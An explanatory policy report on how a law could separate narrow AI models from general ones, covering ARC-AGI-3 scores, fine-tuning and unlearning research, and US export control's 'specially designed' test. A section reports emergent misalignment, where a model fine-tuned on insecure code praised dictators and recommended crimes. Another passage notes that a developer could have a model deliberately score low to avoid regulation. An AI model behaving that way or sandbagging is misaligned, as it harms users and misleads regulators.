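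The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win, and so has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games use only notions that people have from early childhood, such as objects, simple geometry and gravity, and contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

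The score for each level compares the number of actions the model takes, a, with a human baseline, h:

Level score = (h ÷ a)², with h ÷ a capped at 1.15

A model that takes 20 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent for that level. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths in a five-level game. A model that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, therefore gets 6/15 × 25 = 10 percent for the game. This means a model can solve many levels and still get a low score because it took too many actions.

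Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level. When it says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that somebody solved each one, though a typical person may not solve them all. The baseline for each level is the median performance among those who finished it, so a score of 100 percent is probably better than the average participant would get.

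AI models improved very quickly. The foundation's launch results in March 2026 ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The July score in the table comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score. The two November scores on the standard setup come from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (both 2026).

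| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### What counts as unseen

Developers train frontier models on much of the public web, so an evaluator can rarely be sure that a kind of task is new to a model. Hernandez and colleagues had this problem on a small scale, because the ordinary text they used for training might have contained some Python. Without any fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of that text.

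To test whether stray Python in the text explained the effect, the researchers added as much Python as would account for all of it. If stray Python had been the whole cause, they expected the effective amount to double, but it rose 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the effect was real transfer from text. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, in which each stray character counts once, but it does not exclude a mixed one. If training on text made every character of Python worth 3.5 characters, stray code making up only 0.09 percent of the text would produce the same two results.

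Frontier developers' training data are far larger and mostly secret, so outsiders usually have to infer what a model has seen from clues. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though this does not show that it had seen the particular puzzles in the test.

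### Measuring the distance between tasks

Even a newly written task may closely resemble an old one, so a test of transfer needs some measure of how different the new tasks are. Researchers have tried several such measures.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest the exponent α, which is smaller when two kinds of data are closer. It fell from 0.18 to 0.096 when other programming languages made up half the earlier training data, as one would expect. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, uses a related formula:

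Error = (A × p^(−α) + G) × f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of earlier training, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that training can't remove. The letters α, β and E have different meanings from those above. As p grows, A × p^(−α) shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap, which more training of the same kind can't close. Barnett estimated this gap between a language model's general training data and five other collections.

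| Data for fine-tuning | Transfer gap |
|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 |
| Encyclopedia of a fictional universe | 2.57 |

By this measure, a cat's DNA is closer to ordinary text than an English encyclopedia is, and slightly closer than the Enron emails, which were part of the model's earlier training. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn. A small gap can therefore mean either that two kinds of data are similar or that a model gains little from training on the second.

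Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, try to make Chollet's generalisation difficulty computable. They write the solution to each task as a diagram of connected processing steps and compare it with the most similar solutions in the training set. The method gives a number only for tasks that can be expressed in their special programming language, and only if the evaluator has the training set.

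ARC-AGI-3 treats two games as too similar if a single program can play both and is at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions have 400 and 600 lines, a joint solution of 500 lines or fewer suggests that the games overlap. This method helps keep a set of games varied, but it does not measure how different the games are from everything in a frontier model's training data.

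### Training for the format

A developer can train a model for a type of puzzle without seeing the private test puzzles. In a method the ARC Prize Foundation describes, the developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, checks the answers automatically, and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. If this is repeated millions of times, the invented puzzles can cover the possible puzzles so densely that little in the test is new. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions of ARC, whether or not developers intended it.

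Specialised programs can also do well on ARC tests. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained from scratch for an hour and a half, on ARC puzzles alone, and solved 44 percent of a public ARC-AGI-1 set. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports a score of 13 percent on a public ARC-AGI-2 set for a program with no neural network. A small network that learned which actions would change the picture won a 2025 trial of ARC-AGI-3, scoring 12.6 percent on three hidden games. The frontier language models of March 2026 scored far lower on the full test, though with different games.

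By December 2026 the best competition entries were built on language models, but their developers still designed them for ARC. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.6 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model. The system's agents test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions and write confirmed rules into files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it is hard to tell how much of the score is due to the underlying model.

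### How much the setup contributes

A model needs surrounding software, often called a harness, to show it the game, carry out its moves and store its notes. Changing the harness can affect the score more than switching to a new generation of model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticizes the benchmark's official setup. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

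ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 98.6 percent in the adapted one. At medium effort, it scored 38.6 and 98.4 percent. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 in the adapted setup, compared with $26,000 in the standard one.

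*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role. Similar changes by OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3 percent, even though it played the public games, which are easier than the private ones Astra played. Preserving a model's reasoning is also a general feature that helps with any long task and gives the model no information about ARC.

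Software designed around particular games may not help a model on others. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6's score with this harness rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Zeng and colleagues report 99 percent on the public games without changing the models' weights, but this is weak evidence of how the models would perform on unfamiliar games, because anyone designing a harness had access to the public set.

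### Private games and new ones

Defenders of this kind of test answer most of these objections by keeping the tasks secret and unfamiliar. Of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, 110 are private. The foundation deliberately made these unlike the public games to limit the benefit of practising on the public ones. It employs a studio to invent new games and excludes scores on the public set from its official leaderboard.

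These precautions make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the recent results. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the games even though their rules had never been published. It may well have been trained on similar games, so the result is strong evidence of transfer to new games in this format but weaker evidence of transfer to entirely different work.

The foundation can't keep all its games completely secret, because companies run their frontier models on their own computers and need to be sent the games. It tests these models on 55 private games, accepting a small risk of leaks, and keeps another 55 for competition entries that run without internet access. The foundation also has to keep inventing new games, since AI systems went from near zero to a perfect score in eight months.

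### Transfer as a legal line

A cutoff on ARC-AGI-3 would have put Claude Opus 4.6 in the same category as a chess engine in March 2026, even though the model could already write contracts, translate novels and repair software, and so easily met the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. No frontier model would have met a cutoff of 10 percent that spring, though the small network that won the 2025 trial might have. Models became much better at learning unfamiliar games between March and November, but the range of work they could do did not grow two-hundredfold.

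The foundation's precautions guard against inflated scores because companies want to do well on ARC, but a developer hoping to avoid a law's duties would want a low score. Keeping the games secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model to play badly or choosing a setup that discards its reasoning. With the standard setup at medium effort, GPT-6 Astra would have fallen below a 50 percent cutoff that it easily exceeded with the adapted setup. A regulator would have to run the test itself and look for the setup that brings out the most ability.

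Chollet's theory also provides no cutoff for general intelligence. He treats it as a spectrum that depends on the range of tasks considered.

Transfer tests are more useful for checking a developer's claim that a model is narrow. The European Commission's guidelines give no procedure for checking such claims. For a speech-transcription model, an evaluator could write a few dozen tasks that the developer has not seen, such as summarising a complaint or correcting a recipe, and give them to the model without training it on them. If the model does many of them competently, the claim is false.

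Failure is less conclusive. If a model fails all of 20 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it would fail at least 86 percent of the pool, assuming it performed as well as it could. Someone still has to decide which tasks go into the pool, which is the same problem as listing domains.

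## Testing specialised models built from general ones

Many models that companies present as narrow began as general ones. A firm that wants to sell a legal assistant usually starts with a foundation model (the parent), fine-tunes it on contracts and court decisions, and adds instructions to decline other subjects. The assistant may then refuse to discuss medicine while keeping most of what the parent learned about it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that developers typically make domain-specific models this way, and that the best systems in any one field are now general systems that do fairly well in every field.

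The protein model AlphaFold and weather models were each trained for one job from the start. They have never processed a contract, so no legal knowledge is hidden in their weights. By contrast, the range of tasks a fine-tuned assistant can do depends on what the evaluator does to it before the test.

### Three versions of one model

A regulator could test the product as sold, with all its instructions and filters. It could remove these and test the underlying model. Or it could give the model a small, fixed amount of further training before testing it, to restore abilities that fine-tuning has hidden but not erased.

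A hypothetical law lists ten domains. A model is narrow if it passes at most three, general if it passes at least seven, and intermediate otherwise. The results below are invented.

| What the regulator tests | Domains the legal assistant passes | Its category | Domains a weather model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product as sold | 2 | Narrow | 1 |
| Restrictions removed | 6 | Intermediate | 1 |
| After further training | 9 | General | 1 |

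As sold, the assistant answers legal questions and edits letters, and it declines everything else. Without its filters, it can also translate, keep accounts and write code, but it fails at several other tasks because fine-tuning has made it answer them with legal memos. A little training on ordinary conversations stops it from doing this.

Testing the product as sold is cheap and shows what customers actually get. But the company can change the filters the day after the test, and anyone else can too if the weights are public. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that when government evaluators compared the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 with closed American models, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which stay on in the public versions. The European Commission similarly holds that a developer can't avoid classification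 in its systemic-risk tier by pointing to safeguards it has added.

The retraining test needs a training budget large enough to revive old abilities but too small to teach new ones. With enough data, an evaluator could teach a language model almost any text task, and the test would measure the evaluator's effort. The evaluator can check for this by giving the same training to a similar model that never had the ability. If both models reach the same score, the specialised model probably learned the task during the test.

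### Measuring how far a model has moved from its parent

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) ask when a modified general-purpose model should count as a distinct model under the AI Act. Their paper, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, is part of the Joint Research Centre's collection of outside studies. They suggest basing the answer partly on how much the model's behaviour has changed, and describe two direct measures of that change and a set of proxies that take fewer resources to measure.

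One direct measure compares ability profiles. The evaluator finds the ADeLe level of both models in the four abilities that Burden and colleagues chose for the AI Act, then adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

The original model's levels are o₁ to o₄ and the altered model's are a₁ to a₄. An evaluator could measure the distance between the models as the sum of the four differences or as the largest difference alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it includes every change and can track a series of modifications. If one update raises a model's reasoning by 0.3 levels and the next raises it by 0.2, the total distance is 0.5.

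The hypothetical models below all come from a parent with a level of 4.5 in every ability.

| Modified model | Levels | Sum of differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at everything | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Worse at everything | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Much worse at one ability | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The sum is the same for all three, so a large distance shows that a model has changed but not that it has become narrower. The profile also does not cover individual branches of knowledge, so an assistant that had lost its parent model's medical knowledge might still have nearly the same four levels.

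The other direct measure compares the models' answers question by question. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for multiple-choice tests. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, and CAPA corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

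The evaluator calculates the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products. If the parent gives option A 70 percent and option B 30 percent, and the modified model gives them 60 and 40 percent, the agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. The evaluator then averages these scores over all the questions.

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. Suppose each question has four options, and the parent and the modified model assign average probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 to the right answer. They would agree on right answers 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the time, and on wrong ones 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.02 of the time, since there are three wrong options. The total is 0.58. If the observed agreement is 0.79, CAPA is (0.79 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.5. A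 score of 1 means the models always choose the same option with certainty, and 0 means they agree only as often as unrelated models would.

The two measures can give different results. A modified model may keep its parent's ability levels but get different questions wrong, which lowers CAPA without changing the profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act is about a wide range of tasks, and because a regulator could reuse the results to decide whether the model is general-purpose. CAPA is better suited to checking one domain, such as whether a legal assistant still answers medical questions as its parent did.

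Both measures require extensive testing, so a regulator might prefer to look at the cost of the modification, the compute it took, or the amount and variety of data it used. These proxies are easier to measure but hard to interpret, because adding an ability generally takes far more work than removing one, and quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, can damage a model without any training. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want regulators to run experiments first, applying each common technique at several strengths to several models, and to use a proxy only if it predicts the change in ability profiles.

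They set no threshold for any of these measures, because they regard that as a policy choice. They also don't address when a modification stops a model from being general-purpose, so their methods can show that the legal assistant differs from its parent model, but not whether it is still general-purpose.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission already uses compute as a proxy for such a change. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

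For a parent model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP uses 0.01 percent of the parent's training compute and would have to be about 3,300 times larger to reach the threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually uses about 1 percent of the original training compute, and a run of that size would still have to be about 33 times larger.

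Companies often don't know how much compute was used to train a model they have downloaded. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a parent model in the systemic-risk tier and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The run of 10^21 FLOP is below both.

So the firm that made the legal assistant does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model. This settles who has the duties but leaves open whether the assistant is narrow. If the parent's own developer had made the assistant, the Commission would treat the two as one model, whose lifecycle starts with the main training run. If an outside firm modified a systemic-risk model and exceeded the one-third threshold, the Commission would presume that the resulting model also poses systemic risk. A firm could still invoke the exception for narrow models, but the Commission's examples of that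 exception are models trained specifically for one task.

The threshold is a fraction of the compute used to train the parent model. A larger model takes more computation to learn the same amount of new data, so a relative threshold treats large and small models alike. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it mainly forward-looking.

### Removing one domain

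A developer who wants a narrow model could try to remove the parent model's other abilities, but fine-tuning alone usually doesn't remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. The abilities appear to be gone, but a little training on a related task brings them back.

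Unlearning methods try to erase a model's knowledge of a chosen domain after its main training. They often work when first tested, but O'Brien and colleagues report that further training consistently undoes them within several hundred steps.

Leaving the material out of the training data has a longer-lasting effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on sensitive areas of biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8 percent of the documents from the main stage of training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could. Those 300 million tokens are only 0.05 percent of the original training data, so they are a reasonable guide to what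 a small retraining budget might be.

The filtered models lacked certain facts, but they could still read and reason about those facts when someone supplied them in the prompt. Such a model might therefore pass tests in the filtered domain if a regulator gave it a search engine.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much compute to learn medicine as they would have without filtering.

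Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by filtering out medical documents and training the model at regular intervals to predict medical text badly. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for their largest models, which have about a billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
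|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Retraining takes about twenty times as long after suppression as after filtering alone. But these models originally trained on some 20 billion tokens, so even 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about 0.01 percent of the original amount. By this measure, retraining on 0.05 percent of the original amount would undo all four methods.

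A difference in tests may explain why this looks inconsistent with the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found. They tested answers to exam questions, while Glarou and Jaggi's count is based on predicting text. A model may pick up the style of medical papers well before it learns the medicine. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones when retraining ended. For a law about what tasks a model can do, answers to questions are the better evidence.

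Removing one domain from the training data also weakens the model in related domains. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the error on medical questions by 1.27 units, on biology by 0.44 and on other subjects by only 0.03. The filtered model was still general but poor at medicine. If it had passed nine out of ten domains before filtering, it would now pass perhaps eight.

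### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar on a frontier-scale model in October 2026. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more trial-and-error training, which, according to Kimi, covered hundreds of domains. As this training increased, the model got steadily better at breaking into software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks used in the later training. The company removed both before publishing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

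Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent. The released version therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 that the version without the cuts achieved (47.7 of 57.2 points).

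The likely reason is that finding a security flaw draws on much the same knowledge as writing and repairing software. Filtering may work better for biology, which depends more on facts that a model can't work out from other material. Moonshot also built on a model it had already trained, so we can't tell from this result what filtering from the beginning would have achieved. Even so, the result shows that a developer's list of removed material is poor evidence that a model has lost the ability.

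### Keeping only the speciality

To turn a general model into a narrow one, a developer would have to remove nearly all its abilities except the speciality, which may depend on the abilities removed. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task. A network receives a string of ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The hard version covers 16 positions and combines four easy versions that cover four positions each.

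When the researchers trained 40 networks on the easy versions and the hard one together, 27 learned the hard one, because they had learned the steps they needed from the easy versions. None of the 40 networks trained on the hard version alone learned it, even after two billion examples.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. The same is true of AlphaFold and weather models. But some skills may need broad training. Being a good legal assistant is plausibly one of them, because contracts can be about anything from shipping to software.

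A developer could instead train a broad model and cut it down afterwards. Pruning removes the parts of a network that matter least to the chosen task, and brief further training then restores lost performance. On the artificial task, the wanted and unwanted skills often shared neurons, so even the heaviest pruning that preserved the wanted skill left some of the unwanted one recoverable. Adding a training penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero separated the skills and removed the unwanted one.

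Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce a real language model to only the ability to predict Python code. Pruning gave better results for the same amount of data than distilling a new small model or training one from scratch. But after some retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model evidently had no separate group of Python neurons. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unclear how narrow they had become.

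Distillation can leave unintended gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible case. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests. If the accusation is true, Kimi K3 would have had few examples of hacking to imitate, which would explain why it was strong on general benchmarks but weak on hacking. The training that produced K3.1 Pro removed the weakness, whatever its cause.

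### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change how a model behaves on all the others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered an example, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how their model, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

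The 2026 paper traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that exists in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the breadth of the effect comes from the parent model.

Researchers still disagree about the wider explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research in which the size of the effect changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers, and in which the scores did not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

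These experiments measure behaviour rather than ability, but they are relevant to claims that a model is narrow. A model that praises a dictator can do more than write code, even if its developer can truthfully say that the fine-tuning data contained only code. An evaluator who tested only the model's programming would miss the change in its behaviour.

They also show a weakness in the one-third rule. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the fine-tuning data would total 3 million tokens. For a parent model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the one-third threshold is equivalent to about 3.3 trillion tokens, roughly a million times as much.

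### Ancestry or present abilities

One way to classify a specialised model is by ancestry, counting anything made from a general model as general. Wang and colleagues take this view of fine-tuned models. The rule is easy to apply when the parent model is known, and a developer can't escape it by adding filters or training the model to fail a test. The evidence on fine-tuning and unlearning also supports it, since abilities that seem lost often come back with little effort.

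If every model built from a general one counted as general, the narrow category would contain little except models such as AlphaFold, because most specialised products now have a general parent. Developers would gain nothing even if they really had removed a model's other abilities, which would discourage the small, specialised models that Michaud and colleagues think could be safer. Ancestry is also hard to define. A pruned model keeps some of its parent's weights, but a distilled model may have learned nearly everything from its teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights.

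The alternative is to consider only what the model can do now. This fits the wording of the AI Act, under which the test is whether a model "is capable of" a wide range of tasks. It would also treat a pruned model and a model trained from scratch alike if they had the same abilities. But "now" could refer to any of the three versions of the legal assistant, and testing the product as sold would let a developer change the model's category by adding a filter.

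A law could combine the two by presuming that a model with a general parent is general, and letting the developer rebut this with test results. The regulator would then need to examine only the models that developers claimed were exceptions. The required test could depend on who can alter the model. Nobody can recall weights after publication, so the developer of a downloadable model should have to show that it stays narrow after a fixed amount of retraining. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune them, a test with the restrictions removed may be enough, provided the developer has to report any later training.

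## Judging a model by what it was designed for: the export control test

Classifying a specialised model by its ancestry or its present abilities requires someone to test the disputed cases. A simpler alternative is to ask what the developer built the model to do. A weather model would count as narrow because its developer built it to forecast the weather, and nobody would have to list domains or recruit people for comparison. The developer could answer before training begins, and the answer would not change when competitors released better models.

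US export law already judges many goods by what they were designed for. Companies need a licence to send certain products, software and technical information abroad, and many controls apply only to items "specially designed" for a particular use or level of performance. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items with both civilian and military uses through the Commerce Control List, and the State Department controls weapons and other military articles through the U.S. Munitions List.

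### Why the phrase needed a definition

Before 2013, exporters often could not tell what these controls covered. The munitions list included parts "specifically designed or modified" for military electronics, except those in normal commercial use, without further detail. The law firm Clifford Chance (2013) wrote that the old definition had covered simple parts, parts with many uses, militarily obsolete items and items whose design intent was disputed. Companies also wanted the government to confirm that an item was not specially designed merely because someone could use it in a controlled product.

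The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a proposed rule, lists nine objectives for a new definition. One is that exporters, prosecutors and juries can apply it without having to "divine the intentions of the original designer". A 2011 draft would have left some general-purpose parts without a settled status until somebody first used them in a controlled or an uncontrolled product.

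BIS adopted the final definition in April 2013 in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations*, and it took effect that October. The State Department adopted nearly the same wording. ION, which makes seismic survey equipment, had warned that the proposal would lead to stricter controls.

### How the test catches an item

Officials call the structure "catch and release". The first step catches an item in either of two cases:

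- As a result of its development, the item has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions that a control-list entry describes.
- The item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed product.

BIS proposed a definition of "peculiarly responsible" in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but the current regulations explain the phrase only through examples. In one example, a product needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production techniques A, B and C can make a version that runs at 399 megahertz, and adding D and E raises the speed to 400. The manufacturer uses all five techniques, but only D and E are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance.

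Another example is equipment that sets off explosives by an electrical signal. A garage door opener also sends a coded signal, and someone could connect one to an explosive charge. BIS does not consider the opener specially designed for explosives, because its range is short and its coding is less advanced than such equipment usually needs. The test therefore depends on the properties an item was given during development, not on every use someone might find for it.

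The case for parts and software is much broader. Every part for a listed military aircraft meets it, even a bolt, regardless of what the part contributes to the aircraft's performance. The second step exists mainly to exclude most ordinary parts.

### How it releases one

In the list below, an "ordinary" product is one that is not on the control lists or that has only the lightest, anti-terrorism controls. A part escapes if it meets any one of six conditions:

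1. The government has formally ruled that the part belongs in a category that does not use this test.
2. It is a screw, bolt, washer, spring, wire or another of the minor parts on a fixed list.
3. It has the same function and performance as a part of an ordinary product that is or was in production, and any difference in form exists only to make it fit.
4. The developer knew that it would be for use in both controlled and ordinary products.
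5. The developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. The developer made it only for unlisted products, or for a mix of unlisted and lightly controlled ones.

The State Department's version, in eCFR's *Specially designed*, has five releases and leaves out the last.

The releases apply to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, but not to finished products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that the "peculiarly responsible" test alone determines whether a complete aircraft is "specially designed".

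The last three releases depend on what the developer knew during development. In the eCFR text, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if a developer consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. To use these releases, the developer must also have documents from that time, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts, that together support the claim. Later sales make no difference, so a pump developed for both tractors and tanks keeps its release even if the army buys nearly every one made.

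By contrast, the release for parts already in ordinary products does not depend on the developer's intentions. BIS suggests that a company classifying a twenty-year-old component from another manufacturer might rely on this release if it does not know the component's original purpose.

### A bolt and a bearing

A bolt for a military jet is easy to classify. The first step catches the bolt because the jet is a listed product, and the fixed list of minor parts then releases it, regardless of its material or purpose.

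Bearings are not on that list, so a bearing's history matters. The table assumes that no control-list entry names this type of bearing, and that the civilian airliner counts as an ordinary product.

| History of the bearing | Specially designed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developed for the military jet and used nowhere else | Yes | No release applies |
| Developed for both aircraft, with design records to prove it | No | The developer knew of both uses |
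| Developed for both, without records, before the airliner enters production | Yes | The developer cannot prove what it knew |
| Developed for the jet, then used unchanged in an airliner in production | No | The original purpose no longer matters |
| Taken from the airliner and remade in stronger metal to carry heavier loads in the jet | Yes, unless another release applies | Its performance has changed |

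The last row follows BIS's example of a civilian fuel pump. The pump remains equivalent to the civilian version if the manufacturer alters it only to fit a military aircraft, but not if the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that it can pump at a higher pressure.

### A medical model

Suppose a firm fine-tunes a foundation model on radiology reports and patient records to help doctors diagnose patients. Suppose also that an export control entry covers models specially designed to score at least 70 percent on a government test of dangerous virology.

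If the parent model scores 50 percent on that test and the medical model scores 72, fine-tuning supplied the properties that took the model over the threshold, as techniques D and E did. The first step catches the model, even though the firm wanted only better diagnoses. If the parent already scored 75 percent and fine-tuning left the score unchanged, the result is less clear. The firm's work is not peculiarly responsible for the ability, but the model has it as a result of somebody's development, and the definition does not specify whose development counts.

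The second step depends on whether an AI model is software. If it is, the firm could seek a release by showing that it built the model only for use with unlisted hospital equipment. A model with a dangerous ability could then escape control because its developer had a harmless purpose. If the model is instead technology (which in export law means technical information) or a finished product, none of the six releases applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes AI models as "software programs", but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that a later order may have treated a model as technology.

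Suppose a law restricts general models but exempts any model "specially designed" to diagnose patients with at least 80 percent accuracy. The parent model is 60 percent accurate and the medical model 85 percent, so the fine-tuning is peculiarly responsible for the required performance and the medical model qualifies. It qualifies even though it can also draft contracts and write software, because an item can be specially designed for one function and still share properties with other products. The exemption would therefore cover a model that kept most of its parent's breadth. To prevent this, the law would need a second condition limiting what else the model could do, and someone would have to test for that.

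### Reversing the test

Export law treats generality as a reason for leniency. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2012 proposal, for example, general-purpose computer chips would not count as "specially designed" even when a manufacturer puts them in controlled equipment. A law that favoured Aguirre's "Tool AI" would do the opposite and restrict general systems while exempting specialised ones.

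A few control-list entries use the test in reverse. Their notes exclude parts "specially designed" for some uncontrolled product, so an exporter wants the part to meet the definition. BIS says exporters apply only the first step of the test to these notes and skip the six releases. A Tool AI law could likewise list permitted purposes and exempt models whose development tied them to one, though it would have to replace or drop several parts of the export test.

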